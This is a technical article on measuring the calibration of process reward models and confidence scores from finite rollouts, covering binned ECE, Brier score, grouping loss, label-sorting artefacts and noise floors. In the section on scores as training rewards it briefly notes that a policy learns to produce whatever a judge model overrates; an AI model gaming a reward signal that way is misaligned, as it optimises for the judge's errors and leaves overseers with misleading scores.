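# Measuring the calibration of value estimates when the success rates come from a finite number of rollouts

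## Scores, rollouts and expected calibration error

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about eighty of them. Machine-learning researchers apply the same test to models that output probabilities, including the reward models and value models that score a language model's work on math and coding problems. Many researchers interpret a score of 0.8 for a half-finished solution as an 80 percent chance that it will end in a correct answer. Checking this interpretation requires the true chance, which nobody can observe, so researchers estimate it by having the language model finish the solution a few times and counting how often it succeeds.

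### One state and eight rollouts

A *state*, written s, is a question together with a partial solution (the prefix), such as a competition problem for which a language model has set up two equations and solved one. A question with no work attached is also a state. The *policy* is the language model that continues from the state, together with its sampling settings. The definition includes the settings because they change the answers. At temperature zero a model writes nearly the same continuation every time, while at 0.7 its word choices vary, and its final answers may vary too. A *verifier* compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the tests for a coding problem, and marks the attempt 1 or 0. A *rollout* is one sampled continuation from the state to a marked answer.

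The *success probability* p(s) is the chance that a single rollout from s passes the verifier. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define it this way for partial solutions. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, use the same quantity for a question plus whatever evidence the model has. Under both definitions, p(s) depends on the policy. A stronger model continuing from the same partial solution would have a different p(s), so a score that is right for one model could be wrong for another.

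A *process reward model* (PRM) scores partial solutions step by step. Suppose a PRM gives state s the score v(s) = 0.8. To check this score, we draw K = 8 rollouts from s, and 5 succeed. The *rollout label* is the fraction that succeed, 5/8 = 0.625. On this evidence, the score looks 0.175 too high.

How much that gap is worth depends on how far a label tends to stray from p(s). Write Z for the mark of one rollout: 1 with probability p, 0 otherwise. Its mean is p. Since Z can only be 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The average of K independent rollouts keeps the mean and divides the variance by K:

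mean of the label = p(s)

variance of the label = p(s)(1 − p(s)) / K

The first line makes the label *unbiased*, meaning that if we repeated the eight rollouts many times, the labels would average out at p(s). Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, derive both lines and point out that they require only independent rollouts and a verifier that always gives the same mark to the same answer. The language model's distribution over texts can have any shape. We call the average of p(1 − p) over all the states in a dataset the *within-state noise*, or w.

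The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between label and truth. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.177 for 8 rollouts and 0.05 for 100. The gap of 0.175 in the example is therefore about one standard error. If the PRM were exactly right and p(s) were 0.8, eight rollouts would still produce five or fewer successes about one time in five. If p(s) were only 0.5, they would produce five or more about 36 percent of the time, so a result of five out of eight hardly distinguishes the two cases. Eight rollouts also allow only nine possible labels (0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on), so a score of 0.8 can never match a label exactly.

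### From single labels to an average error

Calibration is a property of groups of states, which gives some relief. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should turn out correct. For a PRM, the corresponding group is all the states that receive a score of 0.8, and their success probabilities should average 0.8. Some may sit at 0.6 and others at 1. The *calibration error* is the distance between the score and that group average, averaged over all scores:

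calibration error = E | E[ p(s) | v(s) ] − v(s) |

E is an average over states, and the inner average, E[ p(s) | v(s) ], is only over states with the same score.

With finite data the inner average is the trouble. A PRM's scores vary continuously, so two states rarely receive exactly the same one, and a group of one state has no useful average. The usual way out is to pool states with similar scores. We cut the interval from 0 to 1 into B bins, put each state into the bin that contains its score, and compute the *binned expected calibration error*, or binned ECE:

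binned ECE = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) × | mean score in b − mean label in b |

where n_b is the number of states in bin b and n is the total. Guo and colleagues, who took the measure from a 2015 paper by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, used bins of equal width, and so do many PRM papers; Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, use twelve. In the setting that Guo and colleagues studied, image and document classification, each prediction is either correct or not, which corresponds to K = 1. Rollout labels replace that single outcome with a fraction, and the formula stays as it was. In both cases it is a *plug-in estimator*: it puts sample averages where the definition has true averages, and makes no correction for their noise.

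A *reliability diagram* plots the same information. It has one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the mean label on the vertical. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) credits the classical version to Murphy and Winkler's papers of 1977 and 1987. The diagram does not show how many states each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues mention, so a large gap may come from a bin with only three states.

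### Six states by hand

Here is the running example with five more states, 8 rollouts each, and two bins that meet at 0.5.

| State | Bin | Score | Passes out of 8 | Label | Score minus label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | upper | 0.80 | 5 | 0.625 | +0.175 |
| B | upper | 0.90 | 8 | 1.000 | −0.100 |
| C | upper | 0.70 | 4 | 0.500 | +0.200 |
| D | upper | 0.60 | 3 | 0.375 | +0.225 |
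| E | lower | 0.40 | 3 | 0.375 | +0.025 |
| F | lower | 0.20 | 3 | 0.375 | −0.175 |

In the upper bin the scores average 0.75 and the labels 0.625, a gap of 0.125. In the lower bin the averages are 0.30 and 0.375, a gap of 0.075 in the other direction. The upper bin holds four of the six states and the lower bin two, so

binned ECE = (4/6) × 0.125 + (2/6) × 0.075 = 0.108.

On a reliability diagram, the upper bin's point would lie below the diagonal and the lower bin's point above it. As far as the labels can be trusted, this PRM overestimates promising states and slightly underestimates poor ones. Expected calibration error takes the absolute value after averaging the gaps in each bin, so gaps of opposite sign within a bin offset each other. State B's gap of −0.100, for example, reduces the upper bin's total. Without this cancellation, the average absolute gap per state would be 0.15.

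The *Brier score* (from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on verifying weather forecasts) does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between score and label:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ over states of (score − label)²

The Brier score for the six states is 0.027. Its main advantage is that it is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when the model's score v equals the true success probability p. For a single rollout, the expected squared distance between v and the outcome is (v − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when v = p. The second does not depend on v, which is why, as Park and colleagues note, the Brier score does not usually reach zero even under perfect calibration.

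Binned ECE is zero under perfect calibration, at least with unlimited data. But a model that gives every state the dataset's average success rate also scores zero, because all states fall into one bin, where the average prediction matches the average success rate. Park and colleagues mention this defect, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives it as the reason to report the Brier score and the log-loss (another proper scoring rule) alongside ECE.

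### Why the size of the error matters

Some purposes don't require calibration. In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes N solutions and a PRM picks the one with the highest score. Squaring all the scores would not change which solution is picked. Park and colleagues concede this and point to other uses that depend on the scores' actual values.

One of them is setting a sampling budget. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get at least one success with probability C, the required number of attempts is therefore

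n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

With C = 0.99, a score of 0.8 gives a budget of 3 attempts. If the true probability is 0.625, the right number is 5, but the chance that at least one of 3 attempts succeeds is still about 95 percent, which is tolerable. Overestimates do much more harm on hard problems. A score of 0.5 gives a budget of 7 attempts, but if the true probability is 0.1, the right number is 44, and the chance of a success in 7 attempts is barely more than half. Overestimates therefore cut the budget most on the problems where the policy needs the most attempts, as Ma and colleagues also point out.

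Another use is deciding when to abstain. A system may answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise say "I don't know", ask for more information or pass the case to a person. In a clinical example from Li and colleagues, a small Qwen model was shown the history and an X-ray of a newborn with an intestinal disorder. It named the right diagnosis in 4 of 10 sampled answers, but its untrained confidence was 0.99, so a threshold of 0.9 would have let it answer. Even a model that ranks its cases perfectly can make the wrong choice about whether to answer, because the threshold is set as a probability of being correct.

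Scores also serve as rewards in training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, in its experiments, rewards the policy with a judge model's probability that an answer is correct. If the training algorithm subtracts an average reward, a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere does little harm, but an error that varies from answer to answer does not cancel, and the policy learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. A related method, RLCR, includes the calibration penalty in the reward. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model states a confidence q with its answer and receives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. At q = 0.8, a correct answer receives 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. If the model's true success rate is 0.625, stating 0.8 instead of 0.625 lowers its average reward per answer by 0.175²,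 or about 0.03.

### How many rollouts researchers use

Park and colleagues drew 8 rollouts per prefix at temperature 0.7. Li and colleagues drew 10 answers per state and list the small number as a limitation. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports calibration labels from 16 rollouts per sample. At the upper end, Yang and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question, twice as many as an earlier study they cite.

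The compute required explains much of the spread in rollout counts. Park and colleagues sampled 500 questions for their calibration set, generated 8 solutions to each, and labelled every prefix of every solution. If each solution has ten steps, there are 40,000 prefixes, which take 320,000 generations at 8 rollouts each and 4 million at 100. Yang and colleagues label only the questions, without partial solutions, so 500 questions with 100 responses each take 50,000 generations.

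Under a normal approximation, and in the worst case of p = 0.5, estimating one state's success probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes about 96 rollouts, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 384. The same formula gives a margin of roughly 0.35 for 8 rollouts, though the approximation is crude with so few.

Papers that use the same K can define the label differently. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also samples 8 continuations, but its training data use a "hard" label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. Our state with 5 successes gets a 1, but a state with p(s) = 0.1 also gets a 1 more than half the time (1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57). A hard label may suit a classifier that detects hopeless steps, but it does not estimate p(s). From here on, "rollout label" always means the fraction of continuations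 that succeed.

When Park and colleagues report calibration errors, they call their 8-rollout success rates the ground truth, and they remark in a footnote to a proof that such rates may be noisy. The six states in the table illustrate how much this noise can matter. If all six scores had been exactly right, eight fresh rollouts per state would still yield a binned ECE of about 0.07 on average, compared with the 0.108 computed above. Real evaluations use far more than six states, but a reader can't tell from a published ECE how much of this effect remains, or how much of the reported error comes from the model rather than from the labels and the bins.

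## Calibration on average and accuracy for each state are different targets

Rollout labels make it easy to confuse a PRM's calibration with its accuracy for each state. Calibration requires only that the states sharing a score have that success probability on average, while accuracy requires it of every state. A PRM can therefore be calibrated and still be wrong about every state. For example, if half of the states scored 0.8 have p(s) = 0.6 and the other half have p(s) = 1, the average is 0.8, but the score is off by 0.2 for each state.

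Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to each patient in a group, and 60 percent of them have cancer. Yet everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and only 20 percent in the other half. They also found researchers confusing calibration with accuracy for each individual, partly because they use "posterior probabilities" to mean both a model's scores and the true probabilities.

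### Splitting the squared error

Write c for E[p | v], the average success probability of the states that share a score v. For any state,

v − p = (v − c) + (c − p).

Now square both sides and average over all states. The cross term, 2(v − c)(c − p), disappears: among states with the same score, v − c is a fixed number, and c − p averages zero because c is the mean of p. That leaves

E(v − p)² = E(v − c)² + E Var(p | v).

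The left side is the per-state error. The term E(v − c)² is the calibration error with squares in place of absolute values, and it is zero exactly when the model is calibrated. The term E Var(p | v) is the *grouping loss*, the variance of the success probabilities among states with the same score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) credits this decomposition to a 2015 paper by Kull and Flach. In the example with 0.6 and 1, the calibration term is zero, but the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04 because every score is off by 0.2.

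For a bin, which pools states with different scores, the corresponding quantity is the *between-state spread* t, the variance of p(s) − v(s) among the states in the bin. If all the states have the same score, t is the variance of their success probabilities.

When the comparison is with labels instead of true probabilities, a third term appears. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive it for single outcomes, where it is the average of p(1 − p), the within-state noise w. Averaging K rollouts divides it by K:

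E(v − label)² = E(v − c)² + E Var(p | v) + w/K.

The Brier score against rollout labels therefore overstates the per-state error by w/K on average, and adding states doesn't help.

In most fields the grouping loss is hard to measure because each case has only one outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. If the cases scored 0.7 fall into two equally large regions with average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the variance of the true probabilities at that score is at least 0.01, however much they vary within each region. They mention data with several labels per case as an exception. Rollouts are such data, because the policy can continue from the same state as often as the budget allows.

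### A calibrated score can be useless

In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half of the states have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and the model gives all of them 0.5. The calibration term is zero and the grouping loss is 0.16. Sampling budgets based on these scores would be the same for every state, far too small for the hard states and larger than the easy ones need.

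*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with a real model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, over 416 episodes with a limit of 50 steps each. At every step, the model stated the probability that it would complete the task. These forecasts were far too high, with a calibration error of 0.650. They also tended to be lower in successful episodes than in failed ones. A step from a successful episode had a higher forecast than a step from a failed one only about 29 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

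The team then recalibrated the forecasts with isotonic regression, which maps each score through the best-fitting function that never decreases as the score rises. Since higher forecasts went with fewer successes, the fitted function was flat, and every forecast became 0.110, the success rate averaged over all steps. The calibration error dropped to 0.000, and the Brier score to 0.098, the score for a constant forecast of 0.110 (0.11 × 0.89). By calibration error alone, this was the best of the four forecasts the team compared on that run, although it now gave promising and hopeless episodes the same value. A baseline that used only the step number had a calibration error of 0.009, but its Brier score was 0.089 and it ranked steps correctly 77 percent of the time. Both forecasts were scored on the same outcomes, so the difference of 0.009 in Brier score is a rough lower bound on the constant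 forecast's grouping loss.

The original forecasts did carry information, but they tended to rank steps in reverse. A decreasing function of the forecast would have ranked steps correctly about 71 percent of the time, but isotonic regression cannot reverse an order. No recalibration can separate two states that have the same score, because it replaces each score v with a function of v. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that the best recalibration replaces v with c, which removes the calibration term and leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

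How much recalibration helps varies a lot, even for one model. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer each question correctly and compared its stated confidence with its success rate over 100 responses. On SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, the mean squared error was 0.467, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.027, so nearly all of the error was miscalibration. On the easier TriviaQA, isotonic regression only reduced the error from 0.246 to 0.166. Label noise can explain at most 0.0025 of the remaining error, because w cannot exceed 0.25 and K is 100. Most of the rest is probably grouping loss, meaning that Qwen stated similar confidence for questions with very different success rates. A linear probe, a small model trained to predict the success rate from Qwen's internal activations, reached an error of 0.116 on TriviaQA, so the activations evidently held information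 that the stated confidence lacked.

Yang and colleagues define *capability calibration* as perfect when the score equals the success probability on every question, v(s) = p(s). This target is stricter than calibration on average. The constant forecast meets the usual definition but not this one, so two papers could correctly report opposite conclusions about the calibration of the same model. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* reports a Brier score for individual states and a ten-bin ECE for averages. It adds a "Positive Brier Score", which counts only overestimates. This score also measures accuracy for each state. If a PRM is calibrated on average but gives 0.8 to states with success probabilities of 0.6 and 1, the score penalizes the overestimates at 0.6.

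Which target matters depends on how the scores are used. If a system answers only when its score is at least 0.9, calibration is enough to ensure that at least 90 percent of its answers will be correct in the long run, even when states with the same score have different success rates. Setting a sampling budget for a particular state requires an accurate estimate for that state, so grouping loss makes the budget worse.

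### Unbiased label noise leaves the population calibration error unchanged

Evaluators have to use labels in place of p(s). This adds w/K to the per-state error but, with an unlimited supply of states, adds nothing to the calibration error. The proof is short, but each of its premises can fail in practice.

The first premise is that the label is unbiased:

E[ label | s ] = p(s).

This holds for any K, including K = 1.

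The score must also depend only on the state. A PRM reads the prefix and outputs v(s) without seeing the rollouts, so for a given state the score is fixed and cannot be higher when the rollouts happen to be lucky. This premise is easy to violate by accident. Response consistency, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues test, samples several answers and uses the fraction that agree with the most common one as the confidence. If an evaluator reused those samples for the labels, the errors in the score would be correlated with the errors in the label.

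With both premises in place, average the first equation over all the states that have score v:

E[ label | v ] = E[ E[ label | s ] | v ] = E[ p | v ].

The average label at each score therefore equals the average success probability at that score. The calibration error depends only on those averages and on how often each score occurs, so it is the same whether we use labels or true probabilities. In the group with success probabilities of 0.6 and 1, a single rollout per state gives labels of 0 and 1 that average 0.8. The same reasoning applies to a bin that covers a range of scores.

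It fails when the number of states is finite, because the average label in a bin then differs from its target by a random amount, and the absolute value in the ECE counts a difference in either direction as error. It also fails when the labels are biased, for instance because the verifier rejects some correct answers. It applies only to averages of the label at a given score, not to averages of the score at a given label.

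### What happens when states are sorted by label

Even a perfect PRM shouldn't give scores close to 1 to the states where all eight rollouts succeeded, though someone checking a PRM may well test for this.

Take a PRM with v(s) = p(s) for every state, and let the success probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state with success probability p passes all eight rollouts with probability p⁸. Among the states that do, the mean of p is

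∫ p · p⁸ dp / ∫ p⁸ dp = (1/10) / (1/9) = 0.9,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The labels are all 1 and the scores average 0.9, so a perfect model looks underconfident by 0.1. Many of these states had a success probability of 0.8 or 0.9 and got lucky. For k successes out of eight, the same calculation gives a mean of (k + 1)/10.

| Passes out of 8 | Label | Mean score of a perfect PRM | Score minus label |
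|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

This is regression to the mean. All nine labels are equally common in this example, so an ECE that used the labels as bins would be 0.056 for a model with no error, even with unlimited states. More rollouts reduce the gap, which at the top label is 1/(K + 2), or about 0.01 with 100 rollouts. Grouping by score avoids the problem at any K, since the states scored 0.9 have labels that average 0.9.

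The size of the gap also depends on how the success probabilities are distributed. If nearly every state were either certain to succeed or certain to fail, eight passes out of eight would almost always mean p = 1, and there would be hardly any gap. Tichy (2023) makes this point about sales forecasts in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. Selling ten luxury cars in a day is probably a small dealer's best result in a decade, so a good forecast will have been too low, whereas selling ten bottles of orange juice is probably a poor day for a supermarket, so a good forecast will have been too high. Items that sold nothing were always overpredicted, because any sensible forecast was above zero, and the same is true of states with no passes out of eight.

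Selecting cases by their outcome can even make a bad model score better than a good one. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecast with an "extremist" one that was always 2.5 units higher. The ideal forecast had the lower mean squared error over all the observations (0.67 against 6.96), but the extremist had the lower error over the largest 5 percent (1.61 against 2.12). By the same logic, comparing PRMs only on states where every rollout failed would favour a PRM that scores everything low.

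A milder version of this mistake is to sort problems into easy and hard by their rollout success rates, then report calibration separately for each group. A good model will tend to look underconfident on the easy problems and overconfident on the hard ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, and some explain it partly as regression to the mean. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, note that studies analysing people's stated probabilities as a function of the objective ones had generally found underconfidence, which seemed to conflict with other research. They try to explain the conflict by random error in people's judgments.

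The evaluator can remove the artefact by sorting the states with one set of rollouts and computing the labels from a second set. For the perfect PRM above, the states that passed all eight rollouts in the first set will average 0.9 in the second, which matches their scores. Any gap that remains in a large sample is real, but it may not be miscalibration. The model that scores every state 0.5 would look underconfident by 0.4 on the states at 0.9 and overconfident by 0.4 on the states at 0.1, with any number of rollouts. That gap comes from grouping loss, and closing it requires a model that can distinguish the two kinds of state.

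## Why binned ECE comes out too high in finite samples

With only a few hundred states, rollout noise raises the binned ECE even for a PRM whose scores are all exactly right. The noise would not change the calibration error if the number of states were unlimited. The size of this bias can be calculated from the variance of the gap in a single bin.

### The noise in one bin

Take a bin with n independent states. For each state,

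score − label = (v − p) + (p − label).

The first term varies from state to state with variance t, the between-state spread. The second is rollout noise, with variance w/K if we average p(1 − p) over the states in the bin. Because the label is unbiased for every state, the two terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to

σ² = t + w/K.

The bin's observed gap is the mean of n such differences. Its own mean is the true gap Δ and its variance is σ²/n, so

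E(observed gap²) = Δ² + σ²/n.

A squared calibration error is therefore too high by exactly the variance of the noise. ECE uses the absolute gap instead. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (2021) explains its bias in the same way, since the noise averages zero but is added before the absolute value is taken. The average of an absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the average (Jensen's inequality), so any bias is upward. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls this the *statistical bias*.

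To find its size we need the shape of the noise. With enough states in the bin, the observed gap is roughly normal, with standard deviation τ = σ/√n. Taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the bell curve onto the positive half, which gives a *folded normal* distribution. For Δ ≥ 0 its mean is

E|observed gap| = τ √(2/π) exp(−Δ²/2τ²) + Δ (1 − 2Φ(−Δ/τ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the true gap is zero, only the first term is left, and the mean is √(2/π) τ, or about 0.8τ. The bias fades quickly as the true gap grows. At Δ = τ it is 0.17τ, and at Δ = 2τ it is 0.02τ.

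In the six-state example from the first section, if all six scores are right, t is zero and only the rollout noise is left. The formula then gives an expected gap of 0.059 for the upper bin, which has four states, and 0.089 for the lower bin, which has two. The average weighted by bin size is 0.069, which agrees with the 0.07 given in that section, although the normal approximation is less reliable for bins this small.

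### The floor for a calibrated model

Now let N states fall evenly into B bins, so that n = N/B. If the model is calibrated and σ is similar in all the bins, the expected ECE is

floor ≈ 0.8 × σ × √(B/N).

Suppose an evaluator has 500 independent states and 10 bins, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. The table compares two PRMs on these states, both with a true calibration error of zero. One has perfect scores, v = p. The other is calibrated but coarse. Its scores are right on average, but the success probabilities of the states in a bin differ from their scores with variance t = 0.05, a typical difference of 0.22.

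| Rollouts per state | Expected ECE, perfect scores | Expected ECE, coarse scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.025 |

(For the perfect scores, the table uses each bin's own noise, which is lower near 0 and 1. A single average σ gives 0.046 in the first row.)

More rollouts keep lowering the floor for the perfect PRM, as far as the budget allows, but they soon stop helping for the coarse one. A hundred rollouts per state estimate each state's success probability quite well, but the bin's average still depends on which 50 states fall in it, and only sampling more states reduces that variation. Lowering the coarse PRM's floor to 0.005 would take about 12,700 states, even with perfect labels.

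An evaluator who cares only about these 500 states can ignore t, because the average of v − p over them is a fixed property of the test set. But most published ECEs are meant to generalize to new problems, and for that purpose the random choice of states adds noise.

At 8 rollouts, the coarse PRM in the table has a binned ECE of 0.030 and the perfect PRM has 0.016, although neither is miscalibrated. The perfect PRM is the better model by other measures, but this gap comes from noise rather than a difference in calibration. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees* argues that the noise is unlikely to help some methods and hurt others, so comparisons between methods remain reliable. That is reasonable when the methods face the same noise, but these two PRMs don't.

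The bias also makes well-calibrated models hard to tell apart. With the settings in the first row of the table, three PRMs with true gaps of 0, 0.02 and 0.10 in every bin would have average ECEs of about 0.045, 0.048 and 0.102. Because the bias shrinks as the true gap grows, subtracting 0.045 from every reported ECE would be a poor correction. A later section covers better ones.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

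Binning also hides error when overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Suppose that half the states in a bin have a score of 0.6 and a success probability of 0.8, and the other half have a score of 0.9 and a success probability of 0.7. The scores and the success probabilities both average 0.75, so the bin's true gap is zero, even though every score is wrong by 0.2. This error is miscalibration rather than grouping loss, because the two scores differ and a recalibration function could correct both.

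Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the binned calibration error is never higher than the true calibration error and is often lower. They also show that, for any choice of bins, some distribution of data has a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49.

To see whether this happens in practice, they recalibrated an ImageNet classifier and measured its root mean squared calibration gap on 25,000 held-out images with different numbers of bins. The error was around 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. But finer bins also add noise. If σ² is 0.15, noise alone would raise a plug-in value from 0.020 at 15 bins to about 0.030 at 100 bins and nearly 0.04 at 200. A doubling is therefore evidence of hidden error only if the number of bins is well below 200 or the estimator subtracts the noise.

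Noise raises the ECE and cancellation lowers it, so the net error can have either sign. For example, a PRM that is 0.03 too low in the lower half of each of ten bins and 0.03 too high in the upper half has a true calibration error of 0.03, but its binned error with unlimited data is zero. On 500 states with success probabilities spread as before, one rollout per state would give an ECE of about 0.045, which is too high, and eight would give about 0.016, which is too low. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also finds both outcomes in calculations where the true error is known, and reports that adding bins does not always improve the estimate.

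The hidden errors still raise binned ECE in a finite sample, because they add to the spread of v − p within the bin. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.9, they make t equal to 0.04. If all ten bins were like this, an evaluator with 500 states and unlimited rollouts would report an ECE of about 0.023, although the true error is 0.2.

### A floor that more data does not lower

Narrower bins leave less room for cancellation, so it is tempting to add bins as the dataset grows. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, show what happens if the bins shrink but each still holds only a limited number of observations. Their theorem concerns a perfectly calibrated model with one outcome per case, which corresponds to K = 1. As the dataset grows without limit, the expected squared calibration error approaches

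∫ s(1 − s) / n(s) ds,

where the integral runs over scores s from 0 to 1 and n(s) is the number of observations in the bin that contains s. (If n(s) keeps changing as the data grow, the result gives the lower limit.) The proof is the one-bin calculation from above. A calibrated bin with n observations has an expected squared gap of about s(1 − s)/n, and adding up the bins, each weighted by its width, turns the sum into an integral. If n(s) stays bounded over some range of scores, the integral cannot fall to zero.

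With ten observations in every bin, the integral is (1/6)/10, or about 0.017. The absolute version of the error is at least as large as the squared version, because no gap exceeds 1, so it has a floor as well. Using the folded normal, that floor is about 0.10, and it stays the same as the total number of observations grows if each bin still holds ten.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues weight bins by their width, while the usual ECE weights them by the number of states. The two weightings agree when scores are spread evenly, and the upward bias arises the same way under both. With rollout labels, each bin's squared noise becomes (t + w/K)/n, so extra rollouts lower the floor but remove it only if t is zero. For the perfect PRM with 500 states and 8 rollouts, going from 10 bins to 100 leaves five states per bin and raises the expected ECE from 0.016 to 0.05.

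The theorem doesn't rule out binning if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of states, because the number of states in each bin then keeps rising and the noise shrinks toward zero. It is still sometimes useful as an argument against binning altogether, and the paper it comes from favors measures based on cumulative differences.

### Is the 0.012 on CIFAR-100 below the noise floor?

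*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent author, claims that "the most cited calibration result in deep learning" lies below the statistical noise floor. That result is an ECE of 0.012 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. It comes from Guo and colleagues, whose paper popularised ECE. They recalibrated their networks by temperature scaling, which divides each network's raw outputs by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities.

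The figures in Guo and colleagues are 0.0118 for one network (a DenseNet), 0.0126 for another (a ResNet with 110 layers) and 0.0096 for a variant of the second. They used 10,000 test images and 15 bins. These networks are right about three times in four, so the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome is about 0.19, and σ is about 0.44 if the confidence carries no information. Informative confidences lower it, and 0.4 is a reasonable guess. The floor is then

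0.8 × 0.4 × √(15/10,000) ≈ 0.012.

So a perfectly calibrated network should score about 0.012 on average. Its ECE would vary between test sets with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6σ/√N, or 0.0024, which is enough to account for all three published values. The true floor is probably somewhat lower than 0.012, because confident predictions crowd into the top equal-width bins, and unevenly filled bins produce less total noise than evenly filled ones. The published values are therefore better described as at the floor than below it.

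This weakens the original paper's results less than the preprint suggests. Before temperature scaling, the same three networks had ECEs between 0.10 and 0.17, which noise can't plausibly explain. A Wide ResNet still had an ECE of 0.023 after scaling, more than four standard deviations above the floor. But the data can't support a ranking among the values near 0.01, such as 0.0096 for temperature scaling and 0.0090 for a more flexible method on the same network.

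The Reuters news dataset in the same paper is similar. It has 2,189 test documents and a test error of about 3 percent, so σ is at most 0.17 and the floor at most 0.011. The network already had an ECE of 0.0085 before calibration. Only one of the methods Guo and colleagues tried improved on this, and they suspected there was little left to improve.

Wang means something different by a floor. The preprint studies how well *any* method can estimate calibration error in the worst case, provided that the gap between confidence and accuracy does not change too abruptly. If a small change in score can change the gap by at most L times as much, the unavoidable error with m labelled examples and an error rate of ε is, according to the preprint, of the order of

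(Lε/m)^(1/3).

For the DenseNet, with L = 1, this comes to 0.030, and 0.012 is below that. But the theorem gives only a rate and doesn't specify the constant in front, which the preprint's tables set to 1. In the proof that binning achieves this rate, the upper bounds on the binning bias and on the noise each equal the formula, so their sum is twice the formula. The lower bound also has a logarithmic factor, which the preprint leaves as an open problem.

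For one model on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions, the main text gives a floor of 0.028, but an appendix table gives 0.025. The formula yields 0.025 with the stated inputs.

Unlike the folded-normal floor, the rate includes the error that bins can hide. It is a worst case over all sufficiently smooth patterns of miscalibration. If an evaluator can assume that a model is miscalibrated in a simple way, such as by a wrong temperature, the preprint's appendix gives a much faster rate of 1/√m.

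Its main claim, that better models are harder to audit, depends on errors becoming rare. The floor falls as ε falls, but more slowly. But when a PRM scores partial solutions to hard problems, the success probabilities are usually spread across the whole range, and σ² takes the place of ε.

### Prefixes of the same question are not independent

All the formulas so far assume that states are independent. In PRM datasets they rarely are, because many prefixes come from the same question, as in the 500-question set that Park and colleagues labelled. If something about a question makes a PRM overestimate the success rate from one prefix, it will probably overestimate the rate from the question's other prefixes as well.

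Let ρ be the correlation between the differences (score minus label) of two prefixes from the same question. The variance of the average over m such prefixes is

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The factor in the second bracket is the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics, where interviewers question several people in the same household or village. With 40 prefixes per question and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. A dataset of 500 questions then has 20,000 states, but an average over them is only as precise as an average over 20,000/12.7, or about 1,600, independent states. This *effective sample size* grows in proportion to the number of questions, but ten times as many prefixes per question would raise it only to about 1,660.

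The floor of binned ECE depends on how each question's prefixes are spread over the bins, because only prefixes in the same bin add to that bin's noise. With 8 rollouts per state and ten bins, the floor for the coarse PRM from the table would be about 0.005 if its 20,000 states were independent. If all the prefixes of a question share a bin, as may happen when the question is plainly easy or hopeless, the floor is 0.017. If they spread evenly over the ten bins, only four share each bin, so the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 and the floor is 0.007.

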